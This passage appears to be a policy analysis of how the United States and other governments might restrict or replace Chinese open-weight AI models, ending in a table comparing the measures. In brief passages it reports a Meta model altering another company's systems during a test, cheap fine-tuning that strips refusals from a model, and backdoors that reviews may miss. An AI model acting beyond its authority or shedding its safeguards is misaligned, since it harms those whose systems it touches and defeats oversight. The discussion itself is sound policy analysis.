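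A hosting ban could end much of the reliance on Chinese models in the United States, because those who rely on them are mostly ordinary companies, which obey the law. Criminals would be the hardest to stop. The ban would force every affected company to switch at once.

If Washington ordered Hugging Face, an American website, to delete the Qwen models, the order could push developers abroad to ModelScope, a Chinese one. A developer in Nairobi, for example, would lose the usual place to get the models and could turn there instead.

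A ban on downloading would also face a free-speech challenge. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a challenge to encryption export rules, that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are a harder case because programmers can read source code but not weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

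### The industry letter and its critics

The industry letter defending open weights appeared on July 24, two days after Kratsios and Bessent spoke. Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 the same day. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by August 2 and says that Microsoft organised the effort.

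The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a widely used technique and want governments to address unlawful copying with narrower rules.

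Many of the signatories would lose money if the government restricted open models. The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if five companies run everyone's, and that Microsoft rents out servers for both open and closed models. It says that two signatories, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, have no commercial stake. This slightly understates the Linux Foundation's interest, because its paying members include Microsoft.

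OpenAI signed the letter even though Ball, its head of strategic futures, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" the week before, saying they discourage investment in frontier models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the companies' stance was genuine. Some companies may not be sincere, but we can't judge whether a restriction would work from their motives.

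MacCarthy argues that the campaign succeeded too well. The administration runs a voluntary safety review for advanced models, which developers join partly because they fear export controls if they refuse. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, which MacCarthy attributes partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from the same checks.

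The usual reply is that users can remove any safeguards a review requires. The House committees report that, for an estimated $4,400, someone could reduce the share of dangerous requests that Z.ai's newest model refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. That is true, but a closed model's developer can notice and close the user's account.

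Removable safeguards are a smaller problem for a company worried about its own supplier, because the company won't remove them. A review could measure how easily attackers hijack the model or how badly it follows instructions. It would be much less useful against a backdoor, because reviewers would have as much trouble as anyone else finding an unknown trigger. MacCarthy would require foreign and domestic models to pass a review to gain access to the American market. Chinese developers would then have a reason to cooperate with testers, though they could also decide that offering free downloads wasn't worth the trouble.

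### What governments refuse to run themselves

Governments face fewer legal obstacles when deciding what to run on their own computers. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China and slanted its answers to suit the Communist Party. It suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. That December, Congress ordered DeepSeek removed from Pentagon systems through the annual defence act.

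Other governments had acted sooner. In early 2025, Texas and New York banned DeepSeek's app from state devices, and Australia and Taiwan kept DeepSeek out of government systems. Italy's data-protection authority went further and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

These early rules responded mainly to an app that sent users' questions to China. They make sense for that risk, but a downloaded copy of the model running on an agency's own isolated server doesn't pose it. A ban that names one developer doesn't cover other developers, and it doesn't help officials spot a Chinese model inside a product such as Composer 2.

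The two House committees now want a broader rule that would bar federal agencies from running Chinese models and contractors from using them in government work, with limited waivers. It would also keep the models out of the riskiest jobs in critical infrastructure such as power grids, according to Bot Mutiny. A purchasing rule could reach beyond the government through contractors. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and hotels may find it cheaper to drop Chinese models everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product, but an online shop with no federal contracts could ignore the rule.

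The bar is one of 12 recommendations, which the House Homeland Security Committee groups under five headings:

- building an American alternative
- knowing which models are running
- sharing threat information and strengthening defences
- imposing costs on companies that copy American models illicitly
- setting durable rules and working with allies

None of the headings in the committees' recommendations mentions chips. The first recommendation would create an American open-weight AI initiative. The committees also propose a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials to identify which models are in use. They want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically; CAISI has so far evaluated only some of them.

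The purchasing ban depends on the tracing measures, because a contractor can't certify that its tools contain no Chinese model if its own suppliers haven't said which models they used. The tracing measures would be useful even without the ban. For example, a hospital that knew which of its products ran on Qwen could estimate the cost of replacing them before it had to replace them.

Some of the committees' evidence is a stronger argument for better defences than for bans. The committees call South Korea an early warning because, in the autumn of 2026, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of the country's largest banks. The attack would have worked just as well against banks that had never used a Chinese model.

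### Who would build the alternative

The committees found that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. They therefore blame the American market more than their warnings about Beijing might suggest. Companies are unlikely to leave Qwen for a worse model if a government agency only advises them to and does not require it.

Several American companies publish weights, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Thinking Machines. Reflection AI, a start-up that signed the letter, raised $2 billion in October 2025 with Nvidia among its investors.

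Public money has been much scarcer. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the non-profit Allen Institute for AI $152 million for open models, including $75 million from the government. The full $152 million is about 6% of the reported value of ByteDance's data-centre project in Malaysia.

Congress has so far concentrated on promoting American open models. Chilson (2026) cited a discussion draft called the Open-Source AI Leadership Act in testimony to a House committee in June. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation that would encourage people to adopt American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Publicity might help gpt-oss or Nemotron, which are already competitive in their size class, but it won't produce an American rival to Kimi K3.

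The harder problem is finding someone to keep funding the models. Stout compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing because companies could make money from products around it. Nvidia is in a similar position with open models, since it sells the chips. But Linux grew through many small contributions that stayed useful for years, while a frontier model takes one very large investment and may be out of date within months. Meta paid for several generations of Llama and then stopped.

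American policy could also shrink the supply of American open models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* opposes a proposal to restrict open releases by American developers, arguing that it couldn't slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. Export controls on open models would have much the same effect. Another Just Security article says they would force developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access".

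A better American open model would reduce what users could lose if Chinese releases stopped, without making the models they use in the meantime worse, as chip controls would. Suppose the best Chinese open model is 6 months behind the frontier and the best American one is 12. Chip controls that pushed the Chinese model back to 9 months would halve the gap between the two, from 6 months to 3. An American programme that brought the American model forward to 9 months would also halve the gap, but users would keep access to a model only 6 months behind the frontier for as long as Chinese releases continued.

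### A second supplier or a new flag

A Canadian ministry that moved from Qwen to an American open model would still rely on a foreign supplier. Washington could no more withdraw the ministry's downloaded copy than Beijing could have withdrawn Qwen. The ministry would have to trust an American developer instead of a Chinese one, which most Canadian officials would probably prefer, though tests can miss backdoors in either country's models. It would also still depend on others for new versions. The developer might lose interest, as Meta did, or the US government might cut off foreign access, as it did with Fable in an evening.

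Some American advocates of open models say they want this influence. Just Security argues that whichever country supplies the world's basic models will have "enduring influence over security, standards, interoperability, and trust", and that this country should be the United States. From Nairobi's perspective, American influence of this kind looks much like what Sharma fears from China.

American models would still be an improvement if they were available alongside the Chinese ones. With two good suppliers in rival countries, a user would suffer badly only if both stopped publishing, and neither government could gain much by threatening to stop its own supplier. If Washington promoted American models and also pressed other countries to ban Chinese ones, those countries would again have only one supplier.

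Models from third countries would give users a source outside the United States and China, but few are close to the frontier. Mistral has fallen behind, and Switzerland's public project doesn't compete with the largest Chinese models. A state-backed project that builds on another developer's weights gives a government its own copy and some skilled engineers who would be useful if it had to switch models, but the project still needs a new base model periodically.

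The table compares the measures from the point of view of a company or ministry that uses Chinese open models.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Dependence on access | Dependence on trust | Dependence on future releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | Published weights exempt, and most of the 2025 rule repealed | No effect on Chinese models | No effect | Worse if they stop American open releases |
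| Entity List | Z.ai listed, others considered | No effect on downloaded copies | No effect | May slow the developer, with users still waiting for it |
| Sanctions and supply-chain orders | Threatened | Worse for customers of American hosts | Little effect on copies already in use | New versions harder to get lawfully |
| Ban on hosting or downloading | Not adopted | Worse, since users must switch at once | Moves trust to the replacement's developer | Ends reliance on China by force |
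| Government purchasing bans | In force for DeepSeek in several places, wider American ban proposed | Agencies and contractors must switch | Lower exposure to Chinese developers in government | Lower in government, little change elsewhere |
| AI bill of materials | Proposed | No direct effect | Identifies the developer but can't show hidden behaviour | Makes a switch easier to plan |
| Safety review of open models | Voluntary American review apparently excludes them | No effect on existing copies | Helps with weak security, much less with backdoors | Could delay or discourage releases |
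| American open models | Several available, federal support small | Copies as secure as Chinese ones | Moves trust to American developers | Lower if Chinese models also stay available |
| Open models from other countries | Few near the frontier | Copies as secure as Chinese ones | Depends on the developer and the base model | Lower if the project can train its own successors |
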